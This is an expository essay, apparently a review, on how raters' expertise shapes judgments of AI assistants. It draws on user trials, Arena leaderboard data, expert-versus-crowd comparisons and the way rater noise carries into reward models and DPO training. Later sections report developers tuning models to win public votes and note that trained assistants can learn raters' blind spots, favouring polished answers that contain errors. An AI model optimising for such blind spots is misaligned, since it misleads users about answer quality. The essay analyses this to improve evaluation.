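The best explanation depends on what the learner already knows. In 2003 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues reviewed experiments on teaching materials and described an "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners can stop helping, or even get in the way, as learners gain knowledge. For example, trainees who were new to wiring diagrams learned more from diagrams with written explanations, while more experienced trainees learned more from the diagram alone. The usual account is that people can hold only a little in mind at once. Beginners need the text to make sense of the diagram, but experienced learners use some of that limited capacity to read what they already know.

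An expert who judges answers by how useful they would be to another expert may mark down the one that would help a beginner most. If beginners and experts benefit from different answers, the true gap in helpfulness between two assistants could be narrower for beginners than for experts, wider, or even reversed, depending on how each assistant writes.

A trial led by Oxford researchers shows that users can fail to benefit from much of an assistant's ability. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked each person to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now outdated, and a control group used any source they liked.

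Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3% (GPT-4o 64.7%, Command R+ 55.5%, Llama 3 48.8%). People who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. GPT-4o's users therefore chose the right action at least 20 points less often than GPT-4o did alone. People often left out important details and did not always recognise the correct suggestion in a reply. A doctor who read only the answers the models gave alone would have badly overestimated the benefit. But this doesn't prove that the gaps between the models shrank, since an equal loss for all three would have left them unchanged.

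*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of programmers, provides better evidence about gaps. It gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The rest had one of seven models, which either answered questions in a chat window or suggested code as the person typed. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the smaller CodeLlama-7b on a standard coding test, and people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it (95% confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster). People were not significantly faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. In terms of speed, at least, someone who rated GPT-3.5 only slightly above CodeLlama-34b would have been about right.

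An experienced programmer could finish any of these tasks in under 20 minutes, which limits how much a stronger model can add. Longer tasks leave more room for a difference. In a pilot, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had them spend eight hours making a model-training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Equal helpfulness ratings for the two assistants would not have reflected this difference.

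Two assistants of equal quality can also differ in how much they help. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues studied volunteers in a citizen-science project who watch clips of blood flow in a mouse's brain and decide whether a vessel is flowing or blocked. The volunteers judged some clips alone and others with advice from one of three simulated AI systems, which were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The volunteers were already good at recognising flowing vessels, so they could easily reject false alarms. An AI that raised more false alarms but missed fewer blockages therefore suited them well.

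The benefit also depended on skill. Novices improved with advice but remained less accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some good advice. Highly skilled volunteers usually maintained or improved their accuracy, because they could generally tell when to follow the AI. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the AI, and some of them got worse. A single score for the assistant's quality could not describe how much it helped all three groups.

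Novices may still like strong answers. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using a language model to label the apparent subject expertise of each user and each set of replies. The model labelled 64% of users as novices and 77% of the assistant's replies as proficient or expert. Expert-level replies were associated with higher satisfaction at every level of user expertise, although novices tended to write more when the assistant replied at a level close to their own.

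A language model estimated the satisfaction scores too, and people can be satisfied with an answer that doesn't help them much. Even so, the results count against the idea that strong answers are usually too hard for beginners to follow. An answer can show expert knowledge and still be easy to understand, as the two-sentence warning about ibuprofen does.

### Ratings that miss real differences

A small gap in ratings may be accurate, but only a measure of performance can confirm it. Mozannar and colleagues timed their programmers and asked them to rate the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10, so their study allows that check. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of three models. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

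| Model | Change in time per task | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 5.09 |

People finished tasks 74 seconds faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but rated the larger model almost a point lower. They were also less likely to accept its suggestions as they typed (5%, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7b). Each person used only one model, so the gap in ratings may be partly due to some people rating more leniently than others.

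The participants' comments suggest other reasons for their ratings. In the autocomplete version, 54% of the comments on CodeLlama-34b were complaints that it lacked context, and some people got suggestions in the wrong programming language. In the chat version, the model took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Given these faults, a programmer might sensibly prefer a less annoying assistant to one that saves a minute. The ratings may have accurately reflected what each model was like to use, but been a misleading guide to its effect on speed. People also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they worked about equally fast with both.

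Most of those participants were students. METR's best-known trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years and knew their tasks about as well as anyone could (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

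The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer than they would have without AI.

The developers did understand the tasks. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Ordinary work gives even experienced developers no direct feedback on this, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI to compare the times. The work may also have felt quicker because it was easier. Some developers said that using AI took less effort, and screen recordings showed them spending less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

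Knowing a task well therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate rating of help. But the trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how well developers would judge the gap between two assistants. If they overestimated every assistant by the same 39 percentage points, the error would cancel out, just as leniency does. If they guessed about 20% whichever assistant they used, their estimates would show no gap. One overall estimate from each developer isn't enough to tell which would happen.

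The slowdown is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. The people and tasks that might have benefited most were therefore the most likely to be missing.

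Self-reports also depend on the exact question. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI had tripled the speed of their work. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both sets of answers could be honest, since AI makes it easy to quickly do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. A rater asked "how helpful was it?" may be thinking of either speed or value.

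METR's own staff reported smaller increases in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they were more cautious because they knew about the earlier trial, though it also thinks their work may differ. If the first explanation is correct, telling people about a common error may make their ratings of help more accurate, or it might only make them lower.

### Differences that users notice

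People can see a large difference between assistants when the help is visible and they know what they want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained AI assistants to help people build houses in Minecraft. The player could see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant had to work out the goal from what the player did. In tests with simulated players, an assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper built about 3% of the house. A stronger one, which had learned to plan ahead while uncertain about the player's goal, built about 26%.

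The researchers then recruited 16 people with varying experience of the game. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with each assistant and with an expert human helper. The researchers did not tell them who or what was helping. On a five-point scale, the players gave the weak assistant an average of 1.7, the stronger one 3.1 and the human 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extended at most half a point either side of these averages. People also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with the stronger assistant than when building alone, so its rating reflected real help.

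Players could check each block against the plan as soon as the assistant placed it, and the weak assistant was almost useless, so the comparison was easy. The study doesn't break the ratings down by experience, so novices may have seen a smaller gap than skilled players. But the group as a whole didn't need expertise to notice the difference.

But professionals can miss a difference at first. Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues (2026), in *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree*, studied 12 people who evaluate software usability for a living. In five sessions over three weeks, the evaluators watched recordings of people using products and looked for problems, sometimes with one of two AI assistants. One assistant had instructions to act like a novice evaluator and the other like an experienced one. The experienced version was more accurate and offered a different number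 of suggestions.

In the first session, the evaluators couldn't tell which assistant had more expertise. They began to see the difference in the second, and in the end they rated the experienced assistant significantly higher for efficiency, trustworthiness and completeness. Had the study stopped after one session, it could have appeared that these professionals saw no gap. They knew their field throughout and gained experience with the two assistants over the sessions. They could also check each suggestion against the recording, which gave them feedback that many of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments lacked.

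Their trust also changed for reasons unrelated to which assistant was better. It was high in the first session, fell in the second as the novelty wore off, and then recovered. If researchers collect experts' ratings after weeks of use and lay people's after five minutes, they may mistake an effect of familiarity for an effect of expertise.

### Experts as a standard

Experts' ratings also have problems, especially when a task has no right answer. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while another 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one.

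These percentages are all exact eighths, so they may come from very few scores. If they are typical, each score contains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, but the average rose by only 0.125. Averaging would remove most of that noise, but not differences in what experts value. If half of a panel cares most about originality and the other half about feasibility, the gap between two assistants depends on who is on the panel.

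Experts may also find it hard to explain their standards. Lin and colleagues tried to make a language model score proposals as each expert did. In seven of nine cases, the model matched the expert's scores less often when it was given the expert's written criteria and background than when it was given the background alone. The training method may partly explain this, and the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals. But some of the experts' judgement may depend on things they couldn't put into words, which would make it hard for others to check.

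The experts who judged answers for MultiPref often disagreed as well, and disagreement doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies. Three PhD students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models followed the same written rules. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowd workers and the models, and clearer rules increased agreement. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts or rules. Ambiguity can't explain all of the disagreement, because the crowd workers agreed with the students less than the language models did.

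The same comparison would be useful for helpfulness ratings. If lay people's votes are close on the prompts that divide experts, there may be no clear winner, and a near-tie would be accurate. If lay people split evenly on a prompt where experts agree, the lay people have more likely missed something or wanted something different.

Experts' ratings also depend on what they believe about an answer's source. Inkpen and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors read advice on chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the advice lower with that label, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study also rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. A label that lowers the scores of all AI answers equally doesn't change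 the gap between two AI assistants, but it does distort the gap between an AI and a human. In that comparison, the experts' gap would be less reliable than that of less expert raters.

Experts may struggle most when judging on behalf of people unlike themselves. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people with different levels of skill to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. The most skilled made the worst predictions and tended to underestimate the time, even when Hinds used techniques meant to correct their predictions. An expert who reads an assistant's instructions may similarly fail to notice a step that would leave a beginner stuck.

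Outside experts also did badly at forecasting the result of METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues gave 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists detailed information about the trial and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the machine learning experts predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 38% and the economists predicted 39%, whereas the developers who would do the tasks predicted 24%. AI lengthened the tasks, so all three average forecasts were wrong about the direction of the effect, but the developers' forecast was the closest.

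### Choosing a yardstick

A hospital that wants to know whether an assistant's advice is safe should ask pharmacists or use an answer key. A large gap in the pharmacists' scores matters even if patients see none. If the hospital wants to know whether the assistant helps patients make better decisions, it has to observe patients using the assistant, as Bean and colleagues did. If a company wants to know which assistant people enjoy using, users' ratings are the right measure, even when experts' ratings show a larger gap.

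Finding out which of two assistants benefits people more usually requires random assignment, as in METR's pilot with Fable 5, because people can't say how they would have done with the other one. The people in the trial also need to resemble the intended users, since a result for researchers optimising code is weak evidence of how much a choir's new treasurer would benefit. If the benefit takes time to appear, as when an assistant teaches a skill or sets up a spreadsheet, someone has to measure it again later.

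Researchers could also ask experts and users to estimate the benefit in a unit that can be measured directly, such as minutes saved. Suppose a strong assistant saves beginners 15 minutes more per task than a weak one. Experts who read the conversations estimate the difference at 30 minutes, while beginners who have used both assistants estimate it at 10. The beginners are closer, with an error of 5 minutes compared with the experts' 15, even though their gap is only a third as large and looks severely compressed.

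## Leaderboards built on public votes

A public leaderboard combines votes from many people whose expertise nobody has tested. Whether collecting more votes makes up for any lack of expertise depends on the kind of mistakes voters make.

Suppose model X wins 55% of experts' votes against model Y, a lead of 35 Elo points. Y gives a dangerous answer to one question in five, and experts choose X 95% of the time on those questions. On the rest, Y is slightly friendlier and wins 55% of their votes. One crowd notices everything the experts notice but votes twice as noisily, so X wins 52.5%. A second crowd never notices the danger and gives Y 55% of its votes on every question, so X wins only 45%. The table gives the chance that X comes out ahead.

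| Votes | Noisy crowd | Crowd with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 94% | less than 0.1% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | practically zero |

With enough votes, the noisy crowd correctly ranks X above Y, but X's lead settles at about 17 points instead of 35. If voters are equally noisy about every pair of models, all the leads on a leaderboard shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The second crowd ranks Y first, and more votes make that wrong ranking look more certain.

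Noise can still reorder a leaderboard when votes are scarce. When Zhao and colleagues made a tenth of Arena's votes random, two models moved five places. Those two and a third model together appeared in fewer than 5,500 battles, so a few chance votes could move them past models with similar scores. Zhao and colleagues also defend some votes that look random, because if people with open-ended questions have no clear preference between two models, the models' scores should be close.

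### Experts and crowd workers rank the same models

To test whether real crowds have blind spots that change the order, researchers can rank the same models twice, once using experts' verdicts and once using other people's. Jha did this for the six models in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowd workers judged each pair of answers.

The two experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a separate verdict, so getting one expert verdict per pair requires a rule for settling about half of them. To avoid choosing a rule, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts and crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, or about 265 pairs.

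Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because pairs on which people agree are probably easier to judge. But the figure depends heavily on how one counts splits. If every split counts as a tie, the groups name opposite winners on the same 265 pairs, which are only 2.5% of all 10,461. If a split goes to the answer labelled A whenever one of the two raters chose it, the figure is 29.8%.

These reversals may have little to do with expertise. Suppose that on every pair, each rater of either kind has a two-thirds chance of choosing one answer, a one-sixth chance of choosing the other and a one-sixth chance of calling a tie. Two raters then disagree half the time, as the experts did. Among the pairs where both groups are unanimous, the groups would name opposite winners on

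2 × (2/3)² × (1/6)² / (1/2)² = 9.9%

and give different verdicts on 20.4%. So two groups with identical knowledge and tastes could produce almost the figures that Jha found. Real pairs vary in how clear-cut they are, which would change these numbers somewhat. Better evidence would be a finding that experts agree with crowd workers less often than they agree with each other, but Jha doesn't report that comparison.

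Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, is also a reason for caution. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for chatbots, and its authors and the experts they recruited judged some of the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The rate in MultiPref was similar, at 9.2%, but neither MT-Bench group consisted of ordinary crowd workers.

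In both datasets, the two groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0.87 when two neighbours in a ranking of six swap places. When Jha resampled the data, the 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 1 for MultiPref and from 0.73 to 1 for MT-Bench, so a swap or two would not have been surprising. Switching from experts to crowd workers moved none of the six MultiPref models, while one rule for settling split verdicts, which Jha tried only as a test, moved four.

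However, the crowd workers' verdicts gave one model a win rate 2.1 percentage points lower than the experts' verdicts did, and another a win rate 2.8 points higher. Across the six models, the changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so chance disagreements alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point at most. The crowd workers therefore probably liked some models slightly more than the experts did. These changes are better evidence of a real difference between the groups than the 9.2% is.

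### Why six models may be too few

Jha warns that the matching rankings are weak evidence, because the six models may have been too far apart to change places. Two neighbouring models swap only if a change of raters moves their scores towards each other by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes in score has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If it follows a bell curve, neighbours 4 points apart have about a 6% chance of swapping, and neighbours 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance.

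To estimate the effect on larger leaderboards, Jha kept the best and worst models about 20 points apart and spaced the rest evenly between them. If p is the chance that one pair of neighbours swaps and there are K models, the published figures follow from

P(at least one swap) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that one pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
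| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

Jha trusts these figures because resampling the real data also produced at least one swap 28% of the time. That match looks like a coincidence. The real models were unevenly spaced, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. By Jha's method, the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap must be at least 38%. With all the real gaps, the same method gives a chance of roughly two in three. Resampling gives a lower number because it redraws the pairs of answers but keeps the verdicts that these particular raters gave, so it mostly reproduces the changes in win rate that actually happened.

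The calculation also assumes that a model's change in win rate is unrelated to its rank, which isn't true under compression. If crowd workers merely shrank every lead by a tenth, the best models would lose the most and the worst would gain the most, but the order would stay the same on a leaderboard of any size. Jha's figures for large leaderboards therefore apply only to the changes that compression can't explain. Jha tested whether the order changed but not whether experts' win rates were more spread out, so the study doesn't show how much compression there was.

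The probability of 0.9997 is for at least one swap among 20 models whose neighbours are about one point apart, so picking the wrong one of two neighbours would matter little by the voters' own standard. Real leaderboards are also crowded. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes, and the first model led the tenth by only 26 points, which means winning about 54% of votes between the two. A different group of voters could easily reorder the top ten. If Arena's voters also compress the differences between models, experts might see a much clearer winner among those ten.

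Many researchers now use a language model instead of people to judge answers, and they check it by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. Jha had three such judges each assess 2,500 MultiPref pairs twice, once with the answers in each order. The next table covers the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Agreed with crowd | Agreed with experts |
|---|---|---|
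| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% |

All three judges agreed significantly more with the crowd. In Jha's planned main analysis, which used all the pairs, the differences were only 2 to 4 percentage points, and two of them could be due to chance. The judges were also unreliable, reversing their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but could not test this. Whatever the cause, developers who report how often a judge agrees with humans should also report who those humans were.

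### Expert voters with expert questions

In November 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, tried to separate expert votes from the rest by launching Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. Its *Studying the Frontier* (2025) compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models. The most striking example is a pair of models that were almost tied among general users.

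| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

With a 5-point lead on general prompts, Grok would win 50.7% of votes against Opus. On expert prompts, Opus leads by 105 points and would win about 65%. LMArena attributes the change to experts' higher standards. But the experts also asked different questions, so the change is not clear evidence that lay voters miss a large difference between the models.

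Harder questions could produce the same change even if all voters judged alike. When a single judge did all the voting, GPT-4's lead over a weaker model still depended on the topic. Experts do ask harder questions. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies training data, found that 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine were highly difficult. If Grok handles such questions less well than Opus, a lay voter who saw the same answers might also have preferred Opus.

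The choice of example also exaggerates the contrast. Two models chosen because they are nearly tied on one ranking will usually be further apart on another, even if both groups of voters are equally discerning. To look for compression, LMArena would have to compare the spread of all 139 models' scores on the two rankings, or at least check whether models that are nearly tied on expert prompts are also nearly tied on general ones.

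Separating the two explanations would require non-experts to vote on the experts' prompts, and the existing votes can't substitute for that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes about 128,000 Arena votes and notes that a prompt is almost never used for more than one pair of models. Non-experts and experts therefore hardly ever judge the same answers.

Both models have since been overtaken. In late November 2026, Arena ranked Opus 4.5 54th and Grok 4.1 69th on its general leaderboard, a gap of 15 places. On its leaderboard for software questions, the gap was 42 places, with Opus 45th and Grok 87th (Arena, 2026). Arena selected the software votes by the topic of the prompt and did not test voters' expertise, so the gap can widen without deliberately choosing experts. However, people who ask about software may know more about it than the average visitor, so this comparison doesn't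 isolate the effect of the prompts. The leaders also change with the topic. Claude Fable 5.2 was first for creative writing but eighth overall (Arena, 2026).

### Voters who become harder to please

Arena's voters can also reject both answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses these rejections to test whether people's standards change over time. It covers 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period, such as dated versions of GPT-4 and models with published weights.

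For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share of votes for one of the two answers fell by almost as much as the "both are bad" share rose, while the share of ties hardly changed. Among people who chose an answer in 2024, the stronger model's share averaged 66.5% and showed no trend, with an estimated change of 0.00 points a month and a standard error of 0.13.

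A simple voting rule explains how voters can reject both answers more often without changing their preference between the two models. Under this rule, a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below some minimum standard, and otherwise chooses the better one. When the standard rises, more voters reject both answers, but they have no new reason to prefer one model over the other. In the terms used for Likert ratings, voters become less lenient without becoming better or worse at telling the two models apart.

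Harder questions seem to explain little of the rise in "both are bad" votes. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, the rise shrank only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts it was 1.30. New voters don't fully explain the rise either, because among people who voted over at least a month, the same person's share of these votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Arena identifies voters by network address, though, so some of these "people" may be several people sharing a connection. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had become used to better AI elsewhere.

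The researchers could not see the text of the prompts, so they can't rule out a change in what people asked. They also can't tell whether voters demanded more or looked more closely and noticed more faults. If voters were mainly looking more closely, they might have chosen the stronger model more often, unless they found new faults equally in both. The stronger model's share of votes was flat in 2024, which gives no sign that growing familiarity with chatbots made Arena's voters better judges of which answer was better. That share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by several points, but the data from that year are sparse.

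Absolute verdicts are therefore hard to compare across time. If lay people rated an assistant in 2023 and experts rated it in 2024, the experts' lower scores might have nothing to do with expertise. Chen and colleagues show how to correct for this by including some unchanged models throughout. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 such models, averaging 1.40 points a month. When they subtracted the monthly change measured on pairs without the model in question, the average rise fell to 0.19 points.

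Relative scores can also mislead, depending on how votes for neither answer are counted. Chen and colleagues count both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of the votes that name a winner. If 70% of all votes name a winner, its lead is about 82 Elo points. If only 56% do, after seven months of rising standards, its lead is about 65. The leaderboard would show the models moving closer together although nobody's preference between them had changed. Counting only the votes that name a winner avoids this, but discards the information that many people found both answers inadequate.

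### Adjusting the scores for style

If voters prefer long or attractively formatted answers, a leaderboard's operators can estimate that preference and remove it. Arena calls this style control. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − y + c × difference in style)))

Here x and y are the models' scores and c measures how strongly voters favour some feature, such as length. The leaderboard estimates c together with the scores but ranks the models by x and y alone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the idea to the emotional tone of answers after noticing that newer models on Arena seemed more expressive. LMArena applied style control to its comparison of general and expert prompts, so differences in length and formatting probably don't explain why Opus pulled ahead of Grok.

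Style control can correct the order of models without restoring the distances between them, because it can't account for errors that voters overlooked. In the earlier example, non-experts gave substance a weight of only 0.2 and preferred the weak assistant because it wrote better. The strong assistant led by one unit in substance, so removing the effect of style completely leaves it ahead by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The same adjustment leaves it ahead by 0.8 among experts, who gave substance a weight of 0.8.

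Adjusting scores for length can also remove real differences in quality. A medical answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the other answer left out. If good answers are often longer for reasons like this, some of the effect of quality will be counted as an effect of length. The adjustment also covers only features that someone has thought to measure. If voters are persuaded by a confident tone and the formula has no term for tone, models that sound confident will keep their advantage.

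The same technique can deal with problems unrelated to style. Arena turns some ordinary conversations with one model into comparisons of two, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from these. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company had made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias. Both are easy to correct because Arena knows where each answer appeared and which company made each model, but it doesn't know which answers contain an error that the voter missed.

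### What developers learn from voters

Voters' blind spots do more harm once developers learn about them. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to publish. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. If voters overlook factual errors, a developer who publishes the version with the most votes may be choosing one that is more charming but no more accurate.

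Developers can also train on what people ask and how they vote. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that improvement may be useful, since Arena's prompts come from real people. But the researchers warn that developers may be learning to do well on Arena without improving their models in general.

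The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from LMArena that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. The public votes showed that people liked the customised version's answers, but they were a poor guide to the model people could download.

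### The case for public votes

Arena's operators have good reasons for relying on the public. Voters ask their own questions and know what they wanted from the answers. Arena (2026) tells users that its rankings reflect how models perform in practice because they come from real comparisons. Chiang and colleagues also found that ordinary voters usually agreed with experts. No panel of specialists could judge hundreds of models on subjects as varied as tax law and bedtime stories.

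Arena also says it has always published confidence intervals with its scores, and the votes from ordinary conversations make those intervals narrower. This is a good answer to the complaint that individual votes are noisy, but a confidence interval only describes how much a score might change if the same kind of people voted again. If most of them miss the same errors, the interval will be narrow and the score will still be wrong as a measure of accuracy.

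A leaderboard could run an inexpensive check by having specialists vote on a random sample of battles every month, under the same conditions as the public, and publishing both sets of scores. A few hundred expert votes can't rank 427 models, but they could show whether public votes consistently understate the gaps between models. For instance, if specialists choose the higher-ranked model 70% of the time and the public chooses it 60% of the time, an average lead of about 70 Elo points among the public would be about 147 among specialists. The same sample could show in which subjects specialists and the public have opposite preferences, since stretching the public's scores would not help there.

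Arena has also begun to use evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. These signals still depend on what users notice, even though they don't require anyone to judge which answer was better. For example, a user who downloads a spreadsheet containing a mistake counts as satisfied until they discover it.

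## Preference data and the models trained on it

Training an assistant on leaderboard votes changes it to match voters' preferences, so raters' mistakes can affect how it behaves as well as how it ranks. In training, as in ranking, random mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern.

### How votes become rewards

With r for the score that a reward model gives an answer, the quantity that training reduces for each stored pair is

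loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))))

If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

Suppose many raters judge similar pairs and a share p of them choose the first answer. The average loss is smallest when

r(first) − r(second) = ln(p / (1 − p))

With enough data, the reward gap equals the log-odds that raters prefer the strong assistant's answer. If experts choose that answer 82% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.5. If non-experts choose it 68% of the time, the gap is only about 0.75, so the narrowing in their ratings carries over fully to the reward model.

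A reward model trained on Likert ratings usually learns to predict the average rating a response would get, because it is trained to minimise squared error. Noise in the ratings therefore doesn't change the gap it predicts between strong and weak assistants, but the gap still shrinks if raters are less sensitive to differences in quality.

### Random mistakes

Some raters click the wrong button or choose in a hurry. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, represent such mistakes by flipping each vote with the same probability, ε, whichever answer was better. A share p of votes then becomes

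(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The table shows the effect when ε is 20%.

| Votes for the better answer | After flips | Reward gap | After flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 82% | 69% | 1.52 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still scores higher as long as ε is below 50%. But the largest score gaps shrink the most, and no gap can exceed 1.39.

Chowdhury and colleagues work mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on stored votes without a separate reward model. They correct for flips with a different loss:

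corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded order − ε × loss for the reverse order) / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on clean votes. The developer has to know ε or estimate it by trying several values. The correction also needs more data, because the researchers' proven upper limit on the error is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. Keeping the same limit takes about 2.8 times as many votes when 20% of them are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

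*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested ordinary DPO, which does not correct for wrong labels, on a dataset with a known share of its labels reversed. A reward model then compared the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean that the reversals did no harm. Its win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed.

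The researchers' own method gives less weight to labels that look reversed. It beat ordinary training on the original labels at every flip rate. It also won 52.8% of comparisons when no labels had been reversed, so part of its advantage does not come from correcting reversed labels. At most half of the labels it flagged had been reversed.

### Mistakes that favour polish

Non-experts' mistakes are often systematic. Suppose each pair has one polished answer and one plain answer, and a serious error appears in the polished one half the time and in the plain one the other half. Suppose also that raters miss the error in 60% of cases and then always choose the polished answer. When they notice the error, they choose the accurate answer.

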